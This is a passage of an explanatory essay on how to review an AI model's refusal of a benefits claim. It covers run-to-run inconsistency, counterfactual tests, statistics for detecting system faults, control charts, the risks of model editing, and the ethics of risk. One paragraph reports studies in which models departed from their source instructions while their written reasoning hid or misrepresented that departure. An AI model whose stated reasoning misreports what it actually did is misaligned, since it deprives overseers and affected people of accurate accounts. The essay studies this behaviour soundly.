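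Newer models still answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get every variant in a family right on repeated runs. The same five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so reliably. These figures don't carry over to benefit claims, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

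### Changing one thing at a time

Once the reviewer knows how often the model refuses Ana's original file, they can edit the file and see whether the rate moves. The results might look like this:

| Version of Ana's file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Her statement reworded, with the same facts | 18 |
| Her statement placed before the payroll record | 17 |
| The hotel's name changed | 19 |
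| The payroll record changed to show that the job had ended | 0 |

The small differences could easily be chance. The last row shows that the refusal depended on the payroll record, which is at least relevant to the claim. If moving her statement had cut the refusals from 19 to 6, the outcome would have depended on how the software happened to assemble the file, which isn't relevant under any benefit rule. A reviewer who tries many edits will eventually find one that seems to matter by chance, so surprising results are worth repeating with fresh runs.

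Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. In their evaluation, the researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved by at most 15. An investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2, so an agency could afford one for a disputed claim.

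In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) studied decisions much like Ana's. He took complaints about US financial firms from a public database and had language models rewrite each in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Average gaps between groups were at most half a percentage point, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of this instability.

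The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style. Some of the rewrites had accidentally altered facts. Two AI checkers flagged significant changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but the instability persisted in those that neither had flagged. A reviewer who rewords Ana's statement should therefore check that the new version makes the same claims. Priest also tried putting every complaint into one standard style before the decision. For one system this removed most of the gaps linked to education and social status, but it did not make individual decisions more stable.

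In a simulated assessment for disability benefits, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found that changing how the information was arranged had no significant effect on the decisions of either the models or human experts.

### Counterfactual explanations

An edit that flips the decision gives the reviewer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a different input that would have led to a different output. Usually the most informative one is the smallest. If f is the model, x is Ana's file and d measures how far one file differs from another, the reviewer looks for the file x′ that

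minimizes d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = grant.

Ana might learn that she would have received the benefit if the payroll record had shown wages $90 lower. Other such explanations are possible, depending on the distance measure d, because someone has to decide whether a $90 change in wages is smaller than a one-month change in a date. When a language model's answers vary between runs, the reviewer also has to choose what counts as a flip, such as a grant in most runs.

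A counterfactual explanation shows what would change the output, but not whether the output was justified. The $90 explanation is true whether the agency applied the right income limit or an outdated one. It also doesn't show whether Ana earned those wages. The reviewer needs the benefit rules and evidence from outside the model to settle these points.

### The model's own account of its reasons

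Instead of running experiments, we could ask the model why it refused Ana. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Seven models made simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned over $50,000, and then had to name a change that would reverse the prediction. The researchers gave the changed case back to the model to check whether its prediction reversed.

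Without further instructions, the models named changes that nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually named one that was too small. On the income task, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. If Ana's agency gave her such an answer, she might correct exactly what the model had named and be refused again.

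Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts this text as an explanation only if it identifies every factor that mattered and correctly describes how they combined to produce the answer. Text that doesn't meet this standard can still be persuasive. Karvonen and colleagues found examples in ordinary use where the written reasoning did not reflect what had driven the behaviour.

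*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three models on tasks that required them to stick to a source document. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning dismissed the source as misinformation before the model departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning that it had done so. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, with faithful reasoning in 81% of cases. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, and only someone who had the original instruction could see that the model had switched to a different task. Ana's reviewer would need the agency's instructions for the same reason.

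A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the model wrote that it refused Ana because of her wages, the reviewer can lower the wages and rerun the file. If the refusals continue, something else was causing them.

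Reading the model's internal activity doesn't yet replace this test. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading that activity, but the agent predicted which edits would change a model's behaviour no better with any of them than from the transcript alone. Training a model on the results of such experiments did improve its predictions about itself, but if the agency still has the model, running the edited file is more direct.

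### When nobody can run the case again

The supplier may have retired the model, or the agency may not have recorded which version it used. A newer model can show what would happen to Ana's claim today, but equally accurate models can reach different decisions on her claim, so its decision is weak evidence of what the old one would have done. The reviewer can still judge whether the refusal followed from the stored file and output. They can also compare the old model's decisions on similar files. If it refused nearly everyone whose statement conflicted with a payroll record, the refusal of Ana's claim is unlikely to be due to chance.

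Sometimes the model is still available but the data and systems it used have changed. Rabanser and colleagues note that organisations move databases and change data formats while an agent is in use. If Ana's agency let its model look up her employer online, a rerun might find that the hotel has closed and grant her claim. The reviewer therefore needs copies of what the model retrieved at the time, not just links. If an agent acts as well as decides, a rerun can also have real effects, such as sending Ana a second letter or payment. To prevent this, the reviewer needs a test copy of the systems involved, which has to be reset before each run so that earlier runs don't affect later ones.

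If the agency kept neither the model nor an adequate record, it may be impossible to tell whether Ana was unlucky or would have received the same refusal every time. The agency chose what to keep, so it shouldn't be able to use that uncertainty against her.

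## Telling an expected error from a fault in the system

Even if the model refuses Ana's claim in nearly every rerun, that doesn't show that other people have the same problem. The refusal may still be one of the errors the agency accepted in advance. A reviewer has to work out how much one wrong decision should change their view of the system.

### How much one error should count

In a version of Ana's case, she once worked abroad and her file includes a foreign pension record. Fifty claimants a year have one, and separate software imports these records. From experience with other unusual documents, the reviewer estimates a 5% chance of a fault in how the system handles these records. Such a fault would make the system get 20% of these claims wrong, instead of the usual 0.8%.

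Suppose an auditor draws one of the 50 files at random. It is Ana's, and the decision is wrong. This result is 25 times as likely with a fault as without one (0.20 / 0.008), and statisticians call that figure the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies the earlier odds of a fault by the likelihood ratio:

(0.05 / 0.95) × 25 ≈ 1.32.

Odds of 1.32 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 57%. This result depends heavily on the starting probability. A reviewer who began at 1% would end at 20%, and one who began at 20% would end at 86%.

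Now suppose the agency noticed the group only because at least one of its 50 decisions was wrong and the claimant complained, rather than by drawing a file at random. With a fault, at least one error is almost certain (1 − 0.8⁵⁰ is over 99.99%). Without a fault, the chance is still 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3, and the probability of a fault rises from 5% to about 14%.

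The same wrong refusal can be strong evidence of a fault when an auditor finds it by drawing a single file, and weak evidence when the agency learns of it from a complaint. For example, there might be 100 groups of 50 claimants, five of which have a fault. If an auditor draws one file from each group, the five faulty groups will produce one error on average and the 95 sound groups will produce 0.76, so 57% of the errors will come from faulty groups. If the agency waits for complaints instead, it will hear from all five faulty groups and about 31 sound ones, so only 14% of the groups it hears from will have a fault.

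Checking the other 49 files will probably settle whether the system has a fault, which further argument about Ana's file won't do. If there is a fault, about ten of the 50 decisions should be wrong; otherwise there will usually be one error or none. Each wrong decision multiplies the odds of a fault by 25, and each correct one multiplies them by about 0.81 (0.8 / 0.992).

| Wrong decisions among the 50, including Ana's | Probability of a fault |
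|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 97% |

If the agency already treated foreign pension claims as a separate category, it no longer matters how Ana's case came to the reviewer's attention, because the reviewer has the result for every file. However, the table compares only two possibilities. A fault that raised the error rate to 5% would produce three or fewer errors about three-quarters of the time, so the reviewer would probably miss it.

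### Coincidences that look too unlikely

Courts have struggled with the same problem when doctors and nurses came under suspicion because unusually many of their patients died. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, discusses such cases. A one-in-10-million coincidence is very unlikely to affect any particular nurse, but it will probably affect one of the world's many medical professionals. Similarly, if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that a given day has eight or more is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93%.

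In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients. A witness had put the probability of so many deaths occurring by chance on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later argued that the probability might have been as high as 1 in 25, and de Berk was acquitted in 2010. Biased data collection was one problem. After one sudden death raised suspicion, hospital officials classified eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious.

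A reviewer who already suspects the foreign pension records could make a similar mistake by reading those 49 files more strictly than others. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some investigators. Staff at Ana's agency could mix the 49 claims with ordinary files and decide them all afresh, without seeing the model's decisions.

### Common causes and special causes

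In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, developed a way for manufacturers to decide when a bad result needs its own explanation. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), in *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons*, illustrate it with signatures. Five signatures by the same person differ slightly, which Shewhart's successors call common-cause variation. It comes from the process itself, so reducing it requires changing how the person writes every signature. A sixth signature looks quite different because a colleague forged it. This is special-cause variation, and the remedy is to find and remove the particular cause.

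A manager can make two mistakes here, which are to treat a common cause as special or to treat a special cause as common. Making one of them less often makes the other more likely. Shewhart's control chart is a compromise between them. It plots results over time, with a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. For an average error rate p̄ and n decisions per period, the limits are

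p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄) / n).

Ana's agency decides about 8,333 claims a month and gets 0.8% of them wrong, so its limits, set at three standard deviations, are about 0.51% and 1.09%, or roughly 43 to 91 errors a month. The agency needs to look for a special cause in a month with 110 errors, but not in one with 80. If it set the limits at two standard deviations, it would have a false alarm about once every two years.

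Hospitals have used control charts for decades, and two large trials give mixed evidence on whether they help. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomly assigned 20 of 40 French surgical departments to receive charts every quarter. Staff discussed the charts in team meetings and were expected to investigate any point outside the limits, or two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations. The risk of death or another major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other departments. The programme also included training and improvement plans, so the charts may not explain the whole reduction.

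Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2022), in *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections*, added control charts to the usual monitoring in 29 US hospitals. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual methods. The investigations prompted by the charts found many more lapses in good practice, but infection rates didn't fall. A chart can show a hospital where to look, but someone still has to find and correct the cause.

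Some hospitals now chart the performance of AI. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) monitored software that outlines organs and bones on scans before radiotherapy. They charted how much staff had to correct each outline, with a separate chart for each body part. After a software upgrade, unusually large or small corrections became rarer for the heart but more common for the humerus, the upper arm bone. Staff also noticed the problem with the humerus in their daily work. A single chart for all body parts might have hidden it, because the two changes went in opposite directions.

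An agency often learns the right answer late or never, which makes errors hard to track. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a partial substitute for tracking errors in AI that reads chest X-rays. The method monitors how often the AI reports each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and adds up small deviations until they cross a threshold. This can reveal that the AI's behaviour has changed, although the cause might be a change in the patients.

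Charts can also miss a system fault. A fault in the foreign pension software would cause about ten extra errors a year, less than one a month and far too few to show up among the agency's usual 67. And if the software has always had the fault, its errors are already included in the average the agency uses to calculate its limits. Shewhart would call such a fault a common cause, even though a programmer could correct it in an afternoon. A chart within its limits is evidence that the process is stable, but not that it is free of faults.

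### Deming's funnel

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who popularised Shewhart's ideas, used a demonstration to show what happens when people respond to every error. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and they scatter around it at random. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, lists four rules for aiming the funnel:

1. Leave it where it is.
2. After each drop, move it from its current position by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction.
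3. After each drop, place it as far from the target as the marble landed, on the opposite side.
4. After each drop, place it over the spot where the marble landed.

The second rule sounds sensible but doubles the variance. Call the random error on drop t e_t, and its variance σ². Under the first rule, the marble lands at e_t, measured from the target. Under the second, if the funnel is at f_t, the marble lands at f_t + e_t. Moving the funnel back by that amount leaves it at

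f_t − (f_t + e_t) = −e_t.

The next marble therefore lands at e_{t+1} − e_t. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 2σ², so the typical miss grows by about 41%.

Reshef's table of 15 marble drops, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, shows how adjusting the funnel after each miss can make the misses larger. The second marble lands 3 units to one side of the target, so the operator moves the funnel 3 units to the other side. The third marble would have landed 3 units to that side without the move, and now lands 6 units away. Over the 15 drops, the adjustments increase the largest miss from 5 units to 10.

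The other two rules are worse. Under the third, the marbles swing ever wider from side to side, and under the fourth they gradually wander off. An agency that trained each new model on the previous model's unchecked decisions would risk the same kind of drift as under the fourth rule.

Deming called such adjustments tampering. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) had students fire a catapult, first without adjusting it and then with permission to adjust it to hit a target. The distance between the control limits grew from 11.1 to 28.1 inches. It was 8.9 inches after the students made general improvements, such as holding the catapult steady. Ana's agency would be tampering if it lowered the model's cut-off for granting claims after every wrong refusal and raised it after every wrong payment.

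Deming's lesson applies when each miss is independent of the last. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that such independence is uncommon in industries with continuous processes, where operators have successfully adjusted their processes for decades. If a process drifts, the last error helps to predict the next, and correcting for it reduces the variation. Benefit claims can also drift, for example when a new type of employment contract becomes common.

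The analogy also fails if the model makes the same mistake on every record of the same kind, because one misread foreign pension may well predict another, while the funnel's last miss doesn't help predict the next. Moving the funnel also shifts every later marble, whereas a programmer may be able to correct how the model handles one type of record without affecting other claims. How far this is possible depends on what they change.

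### What a fix can break

Changing a language model is risky because the same internal numbers contribute to many different answers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied negative flips, which are questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong, in updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. In another case, a new model named the howler monkey as the loudest animal, although its predecessor had correctly chosen the blue whale. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best for every task and update.

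These were general updates, not repairs for a single case. Knowledge editing is closer to a patch, because it changes some of a model's internal numbers to alter a particular fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models often gave the new answer even when the researchers reversed the meaning of the question. For example, a model edited to say that someone speaks English would still tend to answer "English" when asked which language the person does not speak. A patch that taught Ana's model to accept foreign pensions might likewise lead it to accept pensions above the income limit.

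Edits can also do damage far beyond the facts they change. *Moir* (2026) describes an earlier stress test in which one round of edits changed less than 1% of a model's parameters but cut its accuracy on unrelated subjects to nearly zero. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three combinations did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, although every edit had apparently succeeded.

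A more cautious editing method left the score on that test unchanged to four decimal places. But the researchers also measured how strongly the model favored its remembered answer over one in a passage they had given it. This preference varied a lot from fact to fact before the edits and 36% less afterwards, even for facts that nobody had edited, so the model had become less able to distinguish cases where it should rely on the passage. This kind of damage matters to a benefits agency, whose model has to weigh claimants' statements against official records.

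An agency would need far fewer than a thousand edits to address one complaint, and it has safer options than editing the model. It could repair the import software, add a rule for one type of record, or send those claims to staff. Whichever it chooses, it should run the old and new systems on the same past claims and look at each decision that changed, because the error rate can stay the same even when the fix causes new wrong refusals.

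### Signs of a fault

Five signs should make a reviewer suspect a system fault, although each can mislead.

| Sign | What it might look like in Ana's case | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable mechanism | The import software treats yearly pensions as monthly ones | Something else may have caused her refusal |
| Clustering in a subgroup | Five of the 50 foreign pension claims are wrong | These claims may be hard for anyone to decide |
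| Recurrence after a fix | The agency repairs the software, and the same misreading appears a month later | The new error may only look the same |
| An error outside the kinds accepted at approval | The agency accepted errors from late notices, but not from misread amounts | The approval may not have listed the accepted kinds |
| A cheap available correction | The record has a field that gives the payment period | The correction may cause errors elsewhere |

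The first sign can be enough to identify a fault without any count. Suppose Ana has a pension of $6,000 a year, but the import software records it as $6,000 a month, which puts her above the income limit. If a programmer finds that the software treats every foreign pension as monthly, nobody needs to calculate the probability of a fault. The reviewer can rerun Ana's file with the correct amount to confirm that the mistake caused her refusal. The agency still has to check the other 49 files, now to find out who else it wrongly refused.

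It's harder to establish how an error arose inside a model that learned its rules from data. For example, the import software might record the pension correctly, and the model might then misread it. The reviewer could take ten other files, change only the way they state the payment period, and see whether the decisions change. If they do, the problem isn't limited to Ana's file.

Clustering is weaker evidence because a group can have a high error rate for reasons the agency can't correct. Payroll records for hotel workers, for example, may be out of date however well the system works. Timing can help separate the explanations. Green and colleagues describe an English neonatal ward where an apparent rise in deaths had raised suspicion. A statistician worked out when the rise had begun, and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the ward's supplier of milk formula had changed. If errors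 on foreign pensions began in the week of a software release, the release is an obvious thing to check.

If an error recurs after the agency has identified its cause and claimed to have removed it, even one repeat suggests that the diagnosis was wrong or the repair was incomplete.

The fourth sign depends on what the agency approved. A new kind of error isn't an expected error just because the total error rate stays below 1%. Similarly, a low crash rate doesn't make it acceptable for a driverless car to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because of this behaviour.

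If an error is easy to correct, the excuse that some errors are unavoidable is weaker, though the error won't necessarily recur. The work of correcting it includes testing what else the correction changes. If the correction is still easy with that testing included, an agency that leaves the problem alone is choosing to keep making the error.

### Searching for groups that the system fails

Sometimes the reviewer has no particular group in mind and has to search for one. The agency can take several thousand decisions that staff have checked and calculate the error rate for every group the files allow, such as each occupation, district and type of document, and then for combinations of these. It can also train a second model to predict which decisions the first one gets wrong. For free text and images, software can group similar files, and someone then has to work out what the files in a group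 with a high error rate have in common.

A search like this will flag some sound groups by chance. With an error rate of 0.8%, a group of 50 decisions exceeds the usual control limit if it has three or more errors, which happens to about 0.8% of sound groups. But if the agency checks 100 separate groups, there's about a 53% chance that at least one will exceed the limit even if all are sound. If it requires five errors instead, the chance of any false alarm among the 100 groups falls to about 0.5%, but the agency will miss more of the weaker faults. It can avoid some of this trade-off by searching one half of its checked decisions and testing any suspicious groups on the other half.

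The risk is greater when the search starts from Ana's case. If her file contains 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million combinations of them, and each defines a group that includes her. Some of these groups will have a high error rate by chance. A reviewer who looks at the results first could settle on hotel workers with foreign pensions who applied in March, and present her refusal as part of a pattern. The agency could also choose a large group in which her refusal looks like an isolated mistake.

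To prevent this, the reviewer should write down the group and the reason for choosing it before counting any errors. The reason should come from how the system works. Foreign pension claims are a sensible group because separate software imports their records, but nothing comparable sets apart people who applied in March.

If the reviewer chose the group because of Ana, it is also safer to leave her own case out of the count. Suppose four of the other 49 decisions are wrong. The probability of a fault is 97% with Ana's case included, but only 56% without it. At 56%, the reviewer needs more cases. It is better to start with foreign pension files that the same software handled in earlier years than to wait for next year's claims, because some of those claimants might be wrongly refused too.

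## Whether a justified policy justifies each decision made under it

Suppose the reviewer finds no system fault. Ana's employer sent its notice late, the model worked as intended, and the decision to refuse her was one of the 800 errors a year that the agency had accepted in advance. The agency might then argue that adopting the model was right, and that refusing Ana was therefore right too. Philosophers have long argued about this kind of inference, mostly with examples about punishment, vaccines and flight paths.

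### Reasons for a rule and reasons for a decision

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) imagines a boy asking his father why a man called J went to jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father says it keeps everyone safe. Legislators justify punishment by its future results, but a judge may jail J only because J broke the law.

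Rawls defends utilitarianism, which judges things by their overall results, against the charge that it would allow officials to punish innocent people. He imagines an institution, "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they think this benefits society. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty or whether they themselves might be next, and the officials' power would be very hard to check. Rawls therefore doubts that anyone could justify telishment by its results.

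On this account, the good results of a practice don't directly justify a decision made within it, because the decision has to follow the practice's rules. Legislators may set an income limit for a benefit because of its effects on the whole country, but an official may refuse Ana only if her income is above the limit. It wasn't, so refusing her was a mistake under the practice's own rules.

The agency could reply that the model belongs to the practice. That depends on what kind of rule a model is. Rawls says that some rules define a practice, like baseball's rule that a batter gets three strikes. A batter who asks for a fourth because it would be best on this occasion hasn't understood the game. Other rules are rules of thumb that sum up past decisions. People adopt such a rule after estimating how often it gives the correct answer, and they set it aside in unusual cases.

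A model trained on past claims looks much more like a rule of thumb. Its developers measure how often it is right, which makes sense only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the model. Legislators could change this by giving the benefit to everyone the model scores above 0.2, whatever their income. Ana could then criticise the law but couldn't say that the model had misjudged her, just as a family that lives too far from a school can't say that a distance rule misjudged their need for a place. But Rawls also requires people to know the rules of a practice and understand them as definitive, which would be hard with a model whose developers can't fully explain its scores.

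Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, treats even moral rules as rules of thumb. He argues that if a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, someone who has no time to think or can't be impartial should follow it. But if someone has worked out the consequences impartially and knows that breaking the rule would do more good this time, he calls following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He compares this to a sailor whose almanac gives the ship's correct position 99% of the time. If the sailor calculates the true position and finds that the almanac is wrong, steering by the almanac would be absurd.

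Once the employer's notice arrives, the agency is in the sailor's position, and it can't keep refusing Ana on the grounds that its model is over 99% accurate. The argument is weaker for the original refusal, when the agency had only its model to go on.

### Risks that were in everyone's interest

The agency has a better defence, which appeals to Ana's own interests instead of the total number of errors. It draws on contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time and don't let many small ones add up to outweigh a large one. For example, they would save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches.

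Most decisions impose a risk, not a certain harm. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposes to measure complaints ex ante, so that a person with a 0.1% risk of death has a complaint only 0.1% as strong as someone facing certain death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticises this view and sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

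| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, with one leg paralysed for life |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die |

Rüger gives full health a value of 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8. For any one child, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A parent who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2, even if life with a paralysed leg were worth 9.9. Since this holds for every child, Frick concludes that Vaccine 2 is justifiable to all of them, including the thousand or so who will die.

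Other contractualists measure complaints ex post. They look at the expected outcome and count the harm in full for whoever will suffer it, even if nobody can say who that will be. With a million children, at least one will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2. That child loses 8 points compared with Vaccine 1, whereas no child can lose more than 2 points by getting Vaccine 1 instead.

| Options | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
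|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99, against Vaccine 1 | 8, against Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 8, against Vaccine 3 | 8, against Vaccine 3 |

Someone who wants to minimize the strongest complaint will therefore prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 on the ex ante view. On the ex post view, they will prefer Vaccine 1 in both comparisons. About 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2 and under Vaccine 3, but Frick thinks it matters that under Vaccine 3 there are particular children whom we know we are leaving to die.

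Ana's agency could make a similar argument. Suppose clerks used to decide the claims and wrongly refused 2% of entitled claimants, while the model wrongly refuses 0.9%. If the model reduced everyone's risk, the agency could tell Ana that it acted in her interest by adopting the model, even though she was unlucky.

 A low error rate isn't enough for this defence, because it doesn't show what Ana's risk was under the clerks.

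### Unequal risks and victims the agency could have identified

The defence also depends on the risk having fallen for Ana, not just for claimants on average. Suppose 3,000 of the entitled claimants are hotel workers like her:

| Group | Entitled claimants | Wrong refusals by clerks | Wrong refusals by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel workers | 3,000 | 60 (2%) | 150 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 87,800 | 1,756 (2%) | 650 (0.7%) |
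| Total | 90,800 | 1,816 | 800 |

The model prevents more than 1,000 wrong refusals a year, so a utilitarian would probably adopt it. But it raises a hotel worker's risk of wrong refusal by three percentage points and lowers everyone else's by about 1.3. If the benefit matters equally to everyone, hotel workers have the strongest complaint even ex ante, and Frick's view would favour keeping the clerks.

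The agency's third option is to use the model but let clerks decide hotel workers' claims. This would result in 710 wrong refusals, and nobody's risk would be higher than before. If the agency knew about the 5%, it would struggle to justify to Ana its failure to do this.

Rüger imagines that doctors have tested all the children and found that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the names, so no one knows which children they are. Each child again has a 99.9% chance of full health, so Frick's view permits this vaccine while forbidding Vaccine 3. Rüger objects that losing a list of names shouldn't make it acceptable to let the same children die.

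Frick discusses a similar case, in which a very expensive test could identify the children. He would permit the vaccine in that case, because there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to learn more about each child. That reasoning doesn't excuse an agency that could have calculated the error rate for hotel workers in an afternoon.

Rüger also argues that the ex ante view allows adding up losses across people, which contractualists reject. In one example, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 strong and one weak. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving each occupant disfigured and at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you should save her, because she would lose 10 points and the others only half a point each.

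If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's prospects are

- 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and
- (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the strong ones.

On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill the person in the weak box. When everyone has the same chance of being in each position, each person's prospects equal the total divided by the number of people, so comparing prospects gives the same answer as comparing totals, as a utilitarian does.

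A person's prospects depend on how we describe them, so the reference class problem also affects moral arguments that rely on prospects. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that, for this reason, the principle of choosing what improves everyone's prospects is not completely defined. Ana had a 0.9% risk of refusal as an entitled claimant, but she was almost certain to be refused as the claimant whose employer was about to send a notice late.

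*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only by objective risk, meaning risk that exists in the world and isn't just a result of our ignorance. The children on the lost list would then keep their full complaint, because their genes had already determined what would happen to them. But Rüger, like Dawid, doubts that such objective probabilities exist.

The ex post view avoids these problems but seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths, never fly, and each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be injured. Each injury is worse for the victim than giving up flying would be for any one passenger, so the ex post view, taken alone, would forbid flying. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism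 Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks this difficulty is general. She argues that many principles meant to avoid adding up harms actually add them up under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks.

An agency that had to avoid every foreseeable wrong refusal would likewise have to stop deciding claims. This is a good reason to reject the ex post view as a test of whether the agency may use a model, but a weaker reason to ignore Ana's actual loss when deciding what to do for her afterwards.

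### Evidence about Ana and evidence about people like her

Ana could also object that the agency reached its decision by judging her on what is usually true of other people. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), with an earlier version of the rodeo example. A thousand people are in the seats, only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence about him. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. By this reasoning the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, collecting money from 499 people who had already paid.

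Most people think the spectator should win, and some discomfort about ruling against the spectator remains even if 90% of the crowd were gatecrashers. This is hard to explain, because courts accept witnesses who are wrong more than 10% of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a guard remembers seeing the man climb the fence, the man's climb presumably caused that memory. The count of paying customers has no such connection to what this man did.

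David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher focus instead on sensitivity in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence for a claim is sensitive if we probably wouldn't have believed the claim had it been false. If the man had paid, the guard probably wouldn't have reported seeing him on the fence, but the organisers' statistics would have looked almost the same. A DNA match can be sensitive even though its weight comes from statistics, because the sample probably wouldn't have matched if someone else had left it.

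They think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If courts hold every spectator liable based on the headcount, a spectator gains nothing by paying, because he will lose the lawsuit either way. Similarly, an agency that accused people of fraud because of their postcode would give them less reason to fill in their forms honestly.

The payroll record in Ana's file is better evidence than a statistic about people like her. Her wages caused the entry, and for most workers the entry would have changed soon after the job ended. If the agency had refused her because few people of her age and occupation are entitled, her own income would not have affected the decision. But the payroll record was out of date for three weeks, and such delays may be common in hotel work.

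Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) questions how fundamental the distinction is. We believe the guard because people who say they saw something are usually right, which is also a generalisation. If statistics are right 90% of the time and an eyewitness 70%, insisting on the eyewitness means accepting more mistakes. Schauer defends many rules that rely on sound generalisations, including a fixed retirement age for airline pilots, even though some older pilots still fly well.

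He is right that nobody can judge Ana without generalising. But this doesn't answer Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's argument about incentives, which holds even if the two kinds of evidence are equally reliable.

### Treating people as individuals

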